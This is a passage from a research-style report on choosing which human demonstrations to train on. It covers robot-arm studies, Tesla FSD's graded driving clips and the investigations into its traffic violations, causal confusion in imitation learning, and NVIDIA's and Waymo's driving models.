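Each filter kept 60 demonstrations when only 16 were clean, so even a perfect detector would have left 44 defective ones in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that it matters which defective demonstrations remain, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a filter removes nearly all of them. The best detector favoured demonstrations that dropped the bowl a little later than the rest, though these were no better to copy.

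The same experiment showed that differences in recording length can inflate detection scores. The defective recordings ran to the 500-step time limit, while the successful ones ended after about 325 steps. Five filters scored 100% at first. After Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, a filter based on the length of the arm's path fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, found that scoring each phase of the task separately, with whichever measure suited that phase, was not the best approach on any of three tasks. The defect lay in one phase, and averaging its score with those of three normal phases obscured it.

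### A test on ordinary human demonstrations

Defects planted in demonstrations are easier to study than the variation among real people. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on three simulated tasks, each with 300 successful demonstrations recorded by human operators of different skill levels. No filter did significantly better than training on all 300. On a task similar to the nut-and-peg one, training on the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set.

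Some filters did much worse than random selection. When one filter kept the 75 demonstrations that added the most variety, the robot succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for 75 demonstrations chosen at random. Of the 75 that the filter kept, 51 came from the less skilled operators and only two from the most skilled.

Xu and colleagues tested CUPID, not Demo-SCORE. Both methods use the robot's own successes and failures, and CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to them. Keeping the three-quarters of demonstrations that CUPID ranked highest gave 82.0%, a gain over the full set too small to distinguish from chance. The results may differ from Demo-SCORE's because of the data. Chen and colleagues mixed clearly different techniques, some of which the robot could not reproduce, while the operators in this test differed mainly in skill.

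The way researchers measure success can also create an apparent gain. Keeping the shortest three-quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%, but those figures came from the best-scoring moment in each training run, measured over 50 attempts. When Xu and colleagues tested the final models over 200 attempts, training on the full set gave 80.5% success and training on the selected set gave 79.5%.

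A process filter did well in one small trial on a real robot arm. *Shades of Success* (2026) scored human-steered demonstrations by how well the arm handled the objects, then trained a model on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot succeeded in nine out of ten attempts on both tasks. When trained on 100 demonstrations chosen at random, it succeeded in five out of ten on one task and six out of ten on the other. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

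### Keeping the good parts

A person may fumble one step of a long task and do the rest well. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes only the fumbled step. A neural network first learns to predict the recorded actions, then marks each demonstration as good or bad by how well that demonstration agrees with the majority. A script then divides the demonstrations into subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. GiB measures how far each subtask strays from the usual pattern in the good demonstrations and drops the subtasks that stray furthest.

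In simulation, the demonstrations came from one expert and five people without technical backgrounds, who made mistakes naturally. GiB raised average success over four tasks from 65% to 73%. Removing every demonstration known to contain a mistake raised it to 71%.

The real-robot task was to put a toy-sized broccoli in a drawer and close the drawer. Two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which they imitated common mistakes.

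| Training data | Full task completed |
|---|---|
| All 60 demonstrations | 15% |
| Only the 40 good ones | 15% |
| After a filter that drops whole demonstrations | 45% |
| After GiB | 70% |

Removing exactly the 20 flawed demonstrations did not raise the success rate, while a less accurate filter tripled it. The flawed demonstrations may have contained steps the robot needed, which would also explain GiB's lead. Each figure comes from only 20 or 40 attempts, so chance may account for some of the difference.

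GiB is a process filter that treats agreement with the majority as a sign of good conduct. Sojib and colleagues say they assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. If most people make the same mistake, GiB will keep it and may drop data from the people who avoided it.

### Flawed successes and useful failures

In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-5.5 inspect images from 350 successful runs by robots, 200 simulated and 150 real. It found a substantive error in 40 of them (about 11%), including collisions, long stalls, picking up the wrong object and having to retry a failed placement. The rate among human demonstrations could be quite different. Some runs with errors are still useful to learn from, since a retry shows how to recover from a mistake.

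Failed runs can also contain good actions, just as wrong answers in mathematics can still teach a language model. Yu and colleagues treated the part of each failed run before the first visible error as reliable. They used the rest to train a small add-on that adjusts the robot's behaviour when the robot seems to be heading for failure. This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 49.5% to 60.5%. Labelling every moment of a run with its final result, and then asking the model for a successful run, instead lowered the average to 40.75%.

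The evidence from failed human attempts is more modest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded 30 successful and 70 failed attempts for each of five real-robot tasks. They added to the training data short segments of the failures that closely resembled segments of the successes. The average success rate rose from 39% to 45%, with gains on four of the five tasks.

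Extra data helped only when it was carefully selected. In a simulated block-stacking task, where trained programs supplied the demonstrations, training on successful examples alone gave a success rate of about 82%. Adding well-chosen segments from less reliable programs raised this to 88%, but adding all their segments cut it to 17%. The best setting kept only about 5% of the extra data.

A filter that selects demonstrations resembling successful ones will mostly keep more examples of what the robot has already seen. It is less likely to keep recoveries, such as when a person regrips a slipping object or backs away from a collision. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) argues that developers should preserve failures systematically, because robots trained mainly on successes see too few of the errors they will meet in use.

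## Tesla's driving clips, chosen for good conduct

Robots fail often enough that a developer can learn from which attempts succeed, but nearly all car journeys end without a crash, even when someone drives badly. Tesla has trained its driving software on recordings of people driving its cars, and it had workers grade how well those people drove.

The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over.

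### From written rules to recorded drivers

According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, which the blogger Philip Greenspun quotes, Tesla's driving software used to identify lane markings, signals, pedestrians and other vehicles in the camera images, then apply rules such as stopping at a red light. Tesla's engineers wrote and updated those rules by hand, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

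The replacement was a neural network that chose a path based on what people did in similar situations. At first it worked alongside the rules. By early 2023 it had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well and became really good after about 1.5 million. Musk saw this need for data as a large advantage over other companies, because Tesla had almost two million cars on the road collecting video.

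In August 2023, Musk showed version 12 of FSD in a live video from a moving car. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had basically none. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign or leaving room for cyclists.

An engineer working with written rules can add a rule requiring the car to stop. A car that imitates people stops if the people in its training clips stopped, so engineers now control much of its behavior by choosing clips instead of writing rules.

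### Looking for a five-star driver

Copying every customer would have produced roughly average driving. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Isaacson that the team used only clips in which people "handled a situation well". Labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met that standard.

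This is a process filter, because the labellers judged how someone drove rather than only whether the trip ended safely. A driver who follows the car in front too closely for several miles should fail, even after arriving unharmed. In practice, conduct and outcome can be hard to judge separately, because handling a situation well may include how it turned out, and graders who know the outcome may judge the conduct differently.

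Tesla's labellers could judge only what the car did, so a driver who slowed down after noticing a child's feet under a parked van would probably get the same grade as one who slowed down to look for a parking space. Some other driving datasets attach a written reason to each action.

A five-star rating also measures good service, which overlaps only partly with safe or lawful driving. Passengers like a smooth ride and a courteous driver, and few would take off a star because the driver kept up with traffic slightly above the speed limit or rolled slowly through an empty junction. If the graders regard a violation as normal, clips that contain it pass the filter.

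### Why "no crash" is too weak a test

Removing only the recordings that ended in a crash would have taken much less work, but it would have filtered out almost nothing. Suppose that 20% of trips include a risky habit, such as following too closely, and that those trips end in a crash once in 10,000, compared with once in 100,000 for other trips.

In a million trips, 200,000 include the habit, and 20 of those end in a crash. Of the other 800,000 trips, 8 do. Dropping all 28 crashes leaves 999,972 trips, and the share with the habit becomes

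199,980 ÷ 999,972 ≈ 19.999%

The same calculation works for any habit. If p is the share of trips that include it, r₁ is the crash rate with it and r₀ the crash rate without it, then dropping the crashes lowers the share by very nearly

p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Since p × (1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the fall is never much more than a quarter of the difference between the two crash rates. The habit makes a crash ten times as likely, but both rates are so small that the difference is tiny. If a developer trained a model on the kept trips, recorded its driving, dropped the crashes and kept repeating this, it would take about 9,000 rounds to bring the habit's share down from 20% to 10%.

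A stricter outcome filter could also drop trips with near misses, which a car can record as sudden hard braking. In the table below, 5% of risky trips and 1% of other trips include a near miss or a crash. The graders in the last row reject 80% of the risky trips and mistakenly reject 5% of the others. The last column assumes a car with the habit crashes as often as a person with it.

| Filter | Trips kept per million | Share with the habit | Crashes per million trips after copying |
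|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 20% | 28.0 |
| Drop crashes | 999,972 | 19.999% | 28.0 |
| Drop crashes and near misses | 982,000 | 19.3% | 27.4 |
| Graders judge the driving | 800,000 | 5% | 14.5 |

Even fairly careless graders do far better than either outcome filter, because they can reject a risky trip that ended well.

An engineer could still use the crashes to identify the habit. Trips with the habit are a fifth of all trips but account for 20 of the 28 crashes, so an engineer who studied the crashes would soon suspect it and could tell the graders to reject it wherever it appears. Demo-SCORE used a robot's failures in much the same way.

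### Stop signs

Conduct is much harder to grade when almost nobody follows the rule. In the August 2023 video, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software and was in the car with Musk, cited data Tesla had analysed and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Elluswamy's figure depends heavily on what counts as a stop, which Kothari does not report.

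Regulators had objected to rolling stops before. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of FSD let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. That version still relied on written rules, so Tesla had deliberately programmed the rolling stop. Version 12 learned it from the drivers in the clips.

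If Elluswamy's figure is right, a network that copied unfiltered driving would come to a full stop about once in 200 times. A network that always took the most common action would never fully stop, because nearly all drivers make the same mistake, whereas the chess players' blunders were scattered.

A developer who wants lawful driving therefore has to discard almost all of the clips. Out of 200,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign, only 1,000 would show a full stop. Graders would also have to be extremely accurate at rejecting rolling stops. If they recognised every full stop but mistakenly accepted 5% of the rolling ones, they would keep 1,000 full stops and 9,950 rolling stops, so only 9% of the kept clips would be lawful. For 90% to be lawful, they could accept no more than about one rolling stop in 1,800.

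A computer could do this check better than a person, since a car records its own speed. But the remaining 1,000 clips would probably be unusual. People are more likely to stop completely when another car is coming, so the clips might contain few empty junctions, which is where the network most needs to learn to stop. Drivers who always stop may also differ from others in ways the developer doesn't want to copy, for example by hesitating too long before setting off.

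The other option is to find demonstrators who follow the rule. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application for European approval, describes its Golden Manual programme, in which trained operators drive the cars by hand to produce high-quality training data. These operators had driven nearly two million miles in Europe. Tesla doesn't specify how strictly they follow traffic law, but a company can instruct its own drivers to stop at every stop sign, which it can't do with its customers.

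The same collection gives results from repeated test drives on set routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%. Only keeping out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate among the 24 kinds of situation tested, while crosswalks and junctions were both above 99%. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a violation. Tesla classed none of the 191 stop-sign failures as safety-critical. Some may have been rolling stops, but the published totals do not separate those from other problems.

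### Red lights and wrong lanes

By late 2026 there were many reports of cars using FSD violating traffic laws. The reports do not show which violations came from imitating people and which came from misread signs, faulty maps or later training. Some may also have come from settings Tesla offers that affect how the car drives. Telling these causes apart would require records that Tesla holds, such as the training clips, their grades and logs of what each car detected.

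The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light.

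Human drivers seldom run red lights the way they roll through stop signs, so imitation is a less obvious explanation here. Some of the reports suggest a perception problem. In a complaint to NHTSA quoted by Carrier Management, a Houston driver said the car drove through red lights and stopped at green ones, and it is unlikely to have learned to stop at green lights from people. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with that location more than a general habit. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

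Imitation isn't ruled out, however. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have come to a full stop at the red light and then driven on. Much of the United States allows right turns on red after stopping, so ordinary recordings contain many cars that stop at a red light and then go. A network could conceivably copy that pattern where it isn't allowed, although none of the reports establish that this happened.

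In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could help settle the question. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for a timeline of every crash, showing how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, and what the system planned to do next. If a car identified a red light correctly and still planned to drive through it, the fault would lie in the driving decision. That would make imitation a more plausible cause, though later training could also have caused the fault.

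Tesla needed more time to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in mid-January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations. NHTSA extended the deadline for those answers to 23 February. Tesla expected to analyse only about ten incidents a week after that and planned to ask for a second extension.

PE25012 was still active in late May 2026, according to Reuters (2026). It is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage before NHTSA can seek a recall. NHTSA has looked separately at crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, where the suspected fault is in how FSD detects reduced camera visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency closed the preliminary stage of that inquiry in March, and Reuters reported in May that it was still investigating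 such crashes.

Some of FSD's errors are not human habits. In a 100-day road trial at the University of Queensland (2026), the car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge that most drivers cross without thinking. It also made other mistakes that an experienced driver would not.

### How Tesla treated speeding

Speeding is a mistake that a system is more likely to inherit, since it is common among human drivers and easy for a grader to overlook. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former engineer for a May 2026 investigation. Five of the former employees said clips of cars using FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called Mad Max. Another reported a car travelling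 at 60 miles per hour in a 25 zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

These clips showed the software driving, so the interviews are evidence about which faults Tesla chose to correct, not about how the Buffalo labellers had graded speeding by human drivers. If Tesla gives speeding a low priority in its software, it may well have tolerated it in the training clips too, but nobody in the interviews says so. The Mad Max reports suggest another cause of the speeding, since Tesla designed that mode to drive more aggressively.

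The interviews also show how hard it is to grade conduct consistently. Former labellers described monotonous, generally low-paid work, high turnover and priorities that kept changing. Four said that managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project dealt with railway crossings, after reports that cars had failed to stop at them. Speeding that ends without incident is less likely to produce a news story, so a company that works this way may be slow to correct it.

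In its Article 39 evidence, Tesla describes a network that imitates high-quality, safe human driving, and says that good handling of traffic rules emerges from this learning. It also requests an exemption so that FSD can match the surrounding traffic even when that means exceeding the speed limit it has detected. Tesla argues that this prevents a car that has detected the wrong limit from driving much more slowly than everyone else.

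To support the request, Tesla analysed moments when its European test cars were above the detected speed limit with at least one other vehicle nearby. After it removed low-speed cases, 680 were left. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic, and it never went faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla compared the car with other drivers instead of with the law, so a car that speeds along with everyone nearby counts as a success. The analysis also leaves out empty roads.

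In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a road-safety organisation, called on European governments to reject two speed functions of Tesla's FSD. It considers one of them, the speed offset, a breach of UN and EU rules. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, EU countries might vote on approving the system as early as 15 December.

Tesla's driverless taxis face a similar complaint in the United States, where a September 2026 petition alleged that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition included three links to video footage. NHTSA opened a file in October to decide whether to grant the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026), which is not a finding that the allegation is true.

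### A test on Belgian streets

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla using FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days to test speeding and overtaking. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026), reported the results in September. The test also received press coverage in November.

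The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels, with an average speed of 44 km/h in those zones, according to *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026). In 90% of the zones, the car displayed the wrong limit to the driver, often showing 50 km/h even though it had just recognised a 30 km/h sign.

A car that recognises the sign but then uses a different limit probably did not learn that fault by copying people. The wrong limit could account for much of the speeding. Imitation might also have contributed, since local drivers may drive at close to 44 km/h, but the reported results don't include their speeds.

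The group also tested six cycle streets, which give priority to bicycles. The traffic code forbids motor vehicles in cycle zones to overtake cyclists or exceed 30 km/h (Belgian police, *De regels van een fietszone*, 2025). FSD did not show the correct speed limit in any of the streets. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times.

Passing a cyclist slowly and with plenty of room is good driving on most roads. A labeller in Buffalo would have had good reason to approve a clip of it, and the network may have learned from such clips to pass cyclists the same way in Belgium. If so, the demonstrators drove correctly, and the error was applying their behaviour where a different rule holds. Better grading of the same clips would not fix this, because the network would need examples from cycle streets and would have to recognise when it was on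 one.

Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them, as one would expect from a filter for five-star driving. The group concluded that this did not make up for the speeding and illegal overtaking. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, replied that the driver remains fully responsible and must be ready to correct the system.

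### Crash rates as evidence of good driving

Tesla's main evidence that FSD drives well is its crash record. In the Article 39 evidence, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions.

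Tesla executives publicly said that FSD was ten times safer than human driving, but Reuters found that they had compared Tesla crashes severe enough to trigger airbags with a federal count that included milder ones. Counting only airbag crashes in both groups reduced the figure to about three. Even that figure is not a reliable measure of FSD's safety, because Teslas are much newer than the average American car, and newer cars of all makes have better safety equipment.

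A low crash rate is also weak evidence that the software obeys traffic law, for the same reason that filtering out crashes barely changes the share of risky trips. Most violations cause no crash, and with FSD a person may step in before a violation leads to one. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to make companies report traffic violations and other incidents that do not end in a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

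## Driving data labelled with the reason for each action

Tesla's graders looked for people who drove well, but even a perfect driver's recordings can teach a model the wrong lesson. A recording shows what the driver did and what was in view, but not what the driver was responding to, so the model has to infer that from patterns in the data.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model trains on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking accurately, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so when it controls the car, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only when the car brakes.

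Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. Neither an outcome filter nor a process filter would prevent it, because in every recording the driver braked at the right moment and for a good reason.

Anything that reveals what the driver was just doing can have the same effect as the light. Suppose a recording stores the driver's action ten times a second, and in one minute the driver starts braking once and stops braking once. A model that always repeats the previous action is right 99.7% of the time (598 of 600 moments), but it will never start braking by itself. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the copycat problem. It also describes an inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

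De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five simple tasks, including three Atari video games. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Two networks of the same design learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a number in the corner of the screen. That network needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played.

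They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in which models learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the models drove, the one that received the path covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though both collision figures varied widely. A developer who chose between these models by how well they predicted the recordings would have picked the worse driver.

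Sound demonstrations therefore don't guarantee a sound learner.

### Finding out what matters

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to experiment with the model's inputs:

1. Train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, by hiding some of them at random during training.
2. Let it attempt the task with different inputs hidden, and record the total score each time.
3. Estimate from these scores how much each input helps or hurts, and hide the ones that hurt.

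A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets. The researchers compressed each Pong image into 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion subsets, so they estimated the effect of each input separately instead of trying every combination. On the two simplest tasks, the method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other Atari game, it did as well as a comparable network trained without the misleading number.

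Another version asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate subsets disagree most. It worked on the simple tasks but not on the Atari games.

Both versions need information that the demonstrations do not contain. On one task, the researchers applied a standard statistical test for causes to the recordings alone, and it wrongly implied that none of the inputs had influenced the demonstrator.

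Trial attempts are easy in Pong but dangerous in a car, and de Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified settings. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the problem. Some blame the model's own errors, which lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that the problem, whichever name it is given, is still a hazard of imitation learning, and that each known case has needed its own fix or expensive questioning of an expert.

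### How NVIDIA labels the reasons

A developer can also tell the model what the driver was probably responding to. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model trained this way. The model takes in camera video, writes a short explanation and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on driving from 25 countries, then fine-tuned it on video segments from a set of 700,000 labelled with reasons. People and AI models wrote these reasons afterwards, without the drivers, so they are plausible explanations rather than records of what the drivers thought.

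NVIDIA found that many explanations in earlier datasets gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, or cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. Others relied on hindsight. A labeller who has watched a whole clip may attribute early braking to a pedestrian who stepped out later, and a model trained on that label learns to explain actions by events that happen after them.

The procedure for human labellers is meant to prevent this:

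1. Software selects clips in which the driver made a clear decision, such as stopping for a red light, and leaves out uneventful ones.
2. The labeller works from a key moment, usually about half a second before the car responds.
3. The labeller watches the two seconds before that moment and lists anything that might affect the driver's decision.
4. The labeller watches the next six seconds, rejects the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and picks the driver's decision from a list of 15 types.
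5. The labeller writes a reason using the causes listed in step 3, along with any relevant route instructions or traffic rules.

A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10–20% of them. They send back circular explanations and prefer the most immediate cause. For example, if a car stops behind another car in a queue, the label should give the stopped car as the reason, not the red light further ahead.

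Rejecting unsafe or illegal clips is a process filter, much like Tesla's, and rolling stops pose the same difficulty for it.

People produce or verify only about a tenth of the labels. AI models such as GPT-5 write the others, and NVIDIA does not list rejecting unsafe driving as a step in that automatic process. It instructs the models to use only the first two seconds when identifying causes, which is probably a weaker safeguard than having a person list the causes before watching the rest.

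NVIDIA checked the automatic labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about them, using a test set of 2,000 examples. GPT-5's answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. On these questions, the structured explanations scored more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form ones.

### What the labels added

NVIDIA fine-tuned three versions of the model on the same clips. One learned only the car's path, one also learned short descriptions of its movements, such as "gentle decelerate", and one learned the written reasons. Each version then generated six paths for each clip in a set it had not trained on. The table shows the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six, so lower is better. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger one has 3 billion.

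| Test | Path only | With movements | With reasons | Gain from reasons over path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m | 2% |
| Larger model | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m | 7% |
| Small model, given the route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 5% |
| The same, in hard situations | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 13% |

The reasons helped in every test, and helped most in hard situations. But descriptions of the car's movements without reasons produced about half of that 13% gain and about 70% of the larger model's gain.

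These figures also measure how well a model predicts recorded driving, which was misleading in the Grand Theft Auto experiment. NVIDIA therefore tested the models in 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator called AlpaSim. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the path-only model. It had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km with reasons. When NVIDIA ignored close encounters that were not the model's fault, the two models' distances were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 km.

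### What reinforcement learning added

NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on the reasons, adding one reward at a time. An AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5 against the labels, and a set of rules checked whether the planned path matched the stated decision. The path errors are larger here because they are measured on the model's most likely path, not the best of six.

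| Training | Path error | Grade for reasons | Match between reasons and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching them | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus penalty for unsafe paths | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its explanations, the explanations improved, but the planned path matched them less often. Rewarding the model for matching the two corrected this. In one example from before the reinforcement learning, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

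The labels mainly made the predicted paths more accurate, while most of the fall in close encounters came when NVIDIA penalised unsafe paths directly.

### Later Alpamayo models

NVIDIA has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1 and released two successors. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary updated in August 2026, Alpamayo 1 scored 0.73 in AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), version 1.5 keeps the original architecture and adds reinforcement learning to align its actions with its reasoning. NVIDIA also changed the underlying vision-language model, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole improvement.

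Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as version 1.5 and was trained on about 3.7 million written reasons, up from 3 million. Its lead over version 1.5 is within the margins of error. In its account of the results, NVIDIA compared the model with version 1.5 and with general-purpose AI models, but not with a version trained on paths alone. The effect of the reasons is therefore much clearer for Alpamayo-R1 than for Alpamayo 2 Super.

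Alpamayo 2 Super can also label new clips. By default, it receives the path the car took next. If a clip has no record of that path, the model can predict one and treat it as what the driver did, so the label may explain a decision that the driver never made. Another NVIDIA model compared its labels on 8,000 clips with those of experts and gave them a similarity score of 0.652.

Written reasons are probably not essential for good driving in the AlpaSim simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model that scored higher there than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, though its 68 million parameters make it less than 1% of the size of either. Its developers designed its three-stage training partly to counter the copycat problem.

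Generating reasons also takes time. In the original Alpamayo, the explanation took up 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan. NVIDIA now offers the large models mainly as teachers for smaller ones that can run inside a car.

### What Waymo's imitators lacked

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had reported years earlier that a model trained only to copy drivers could not handle complex situations, even with 30 million examples (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018, *ChauffeurNet*). Its researchers added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving and penalised the model for events such as collisions.

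Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured what such a penalty changes. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. The penalty applied when the simulated car came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and it grew as the gap closed. Training maximised

expected reward + λ × average of log p(a | s)

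where the reward consists of the penalties, the second term is ordinary behaviour cloning and λ sets the balance between them.

Behaviour cloning gives a model no direct information that a collision is worse than any other departure from the recording. If the recorded driver passes a parked car with 20 centimetres to spare, a model that drifts 30 centimetres away from the car does no harm, while one that drifts 30 centimetres towards it crashes. Pure imitation can penalise both errors equally.

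The table shows how often the simulated car hit something or left the road under each method. The hardest 1% are the segments that a separate model rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove them.

| Method | All driving | Hardest 1% | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.6% | 5.8% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 2.5% | 4.2% | 97% |
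| Reinforcement learning only | 5.6% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Imitation plus penalty | 2.8% | 2.6% | 88% |

In the hardest situations, the penalty cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all driving, it did not improve on that method, and the car made less progress.

The two methods also failed in different ways. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each. Other vehicles hit the penalised car in 15 of its failures, compared with six for the better imitation method. Some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. The penalised car entered the wrong lane or merged badly in seven of its failures, compared with none for the imitation method. The penalty covered collisions and road edges but not traffic rules, which the car could learn only from the human recordings.

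*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common training sequence for driving software, in which a model first imitates selected examples of good driving and then uses reinforcement learning to improve in rare, dangerous situations.

### Selecting clips by difficulty or safety

Lu and colleagues also tested whether behaviour cloning works better on difficult clips. They drew the difficult sets from a separate collection of recordings, so the training sets differed in more than difficulty.

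| Training data | Segments | Failures, all driving | Failures, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.4 million | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| Hardest 10% | 400,000 | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Hardest 1% | 40,000 | 6.9% | 7.7% |

Training on only the hardest tenth of segments reduced failures even in ordinary driving. The hardest 1% alone gave the model too little data to learn ordinary driving well. Like Demo-SCORE, this filter uses a machine's failures to choose which human recordings to train on.

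Filtering demonstrations for safety can remove many more of them than filtering for success. *DiscoDemo* (2026) reports that, among successful machine-made demonstrations for a robot arm, only 31% on one task and 24% on another met the safety criteria. An outcome filter would therefore have kept at least two unsafe demonstrations for every safe one. When the researchers also discouraged unsafe contact while generating the demonstrations, the safe shares rose to 50% and 46%. These figures describe only the demonstrations, and a robot trained on them could still behave unsafely.

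## Human-written programs sorted by whether they pass tests

A computer can check a program by running it on test inputs and comparing its output with the right answers, whereas a person has to decide what counts as safe driving. Programming contests judge entrants this way, and their archives hold millions of correct and incorrect programs. DeepMind used these archives to train AlphaCode, which in 2022 became the first AI system to perform competitively with human entrants.

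AlphaCode and Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, learned from programs that people wrote. The newer coding agents in this section learned from runs by other AI models.

### Twelve million contest entries

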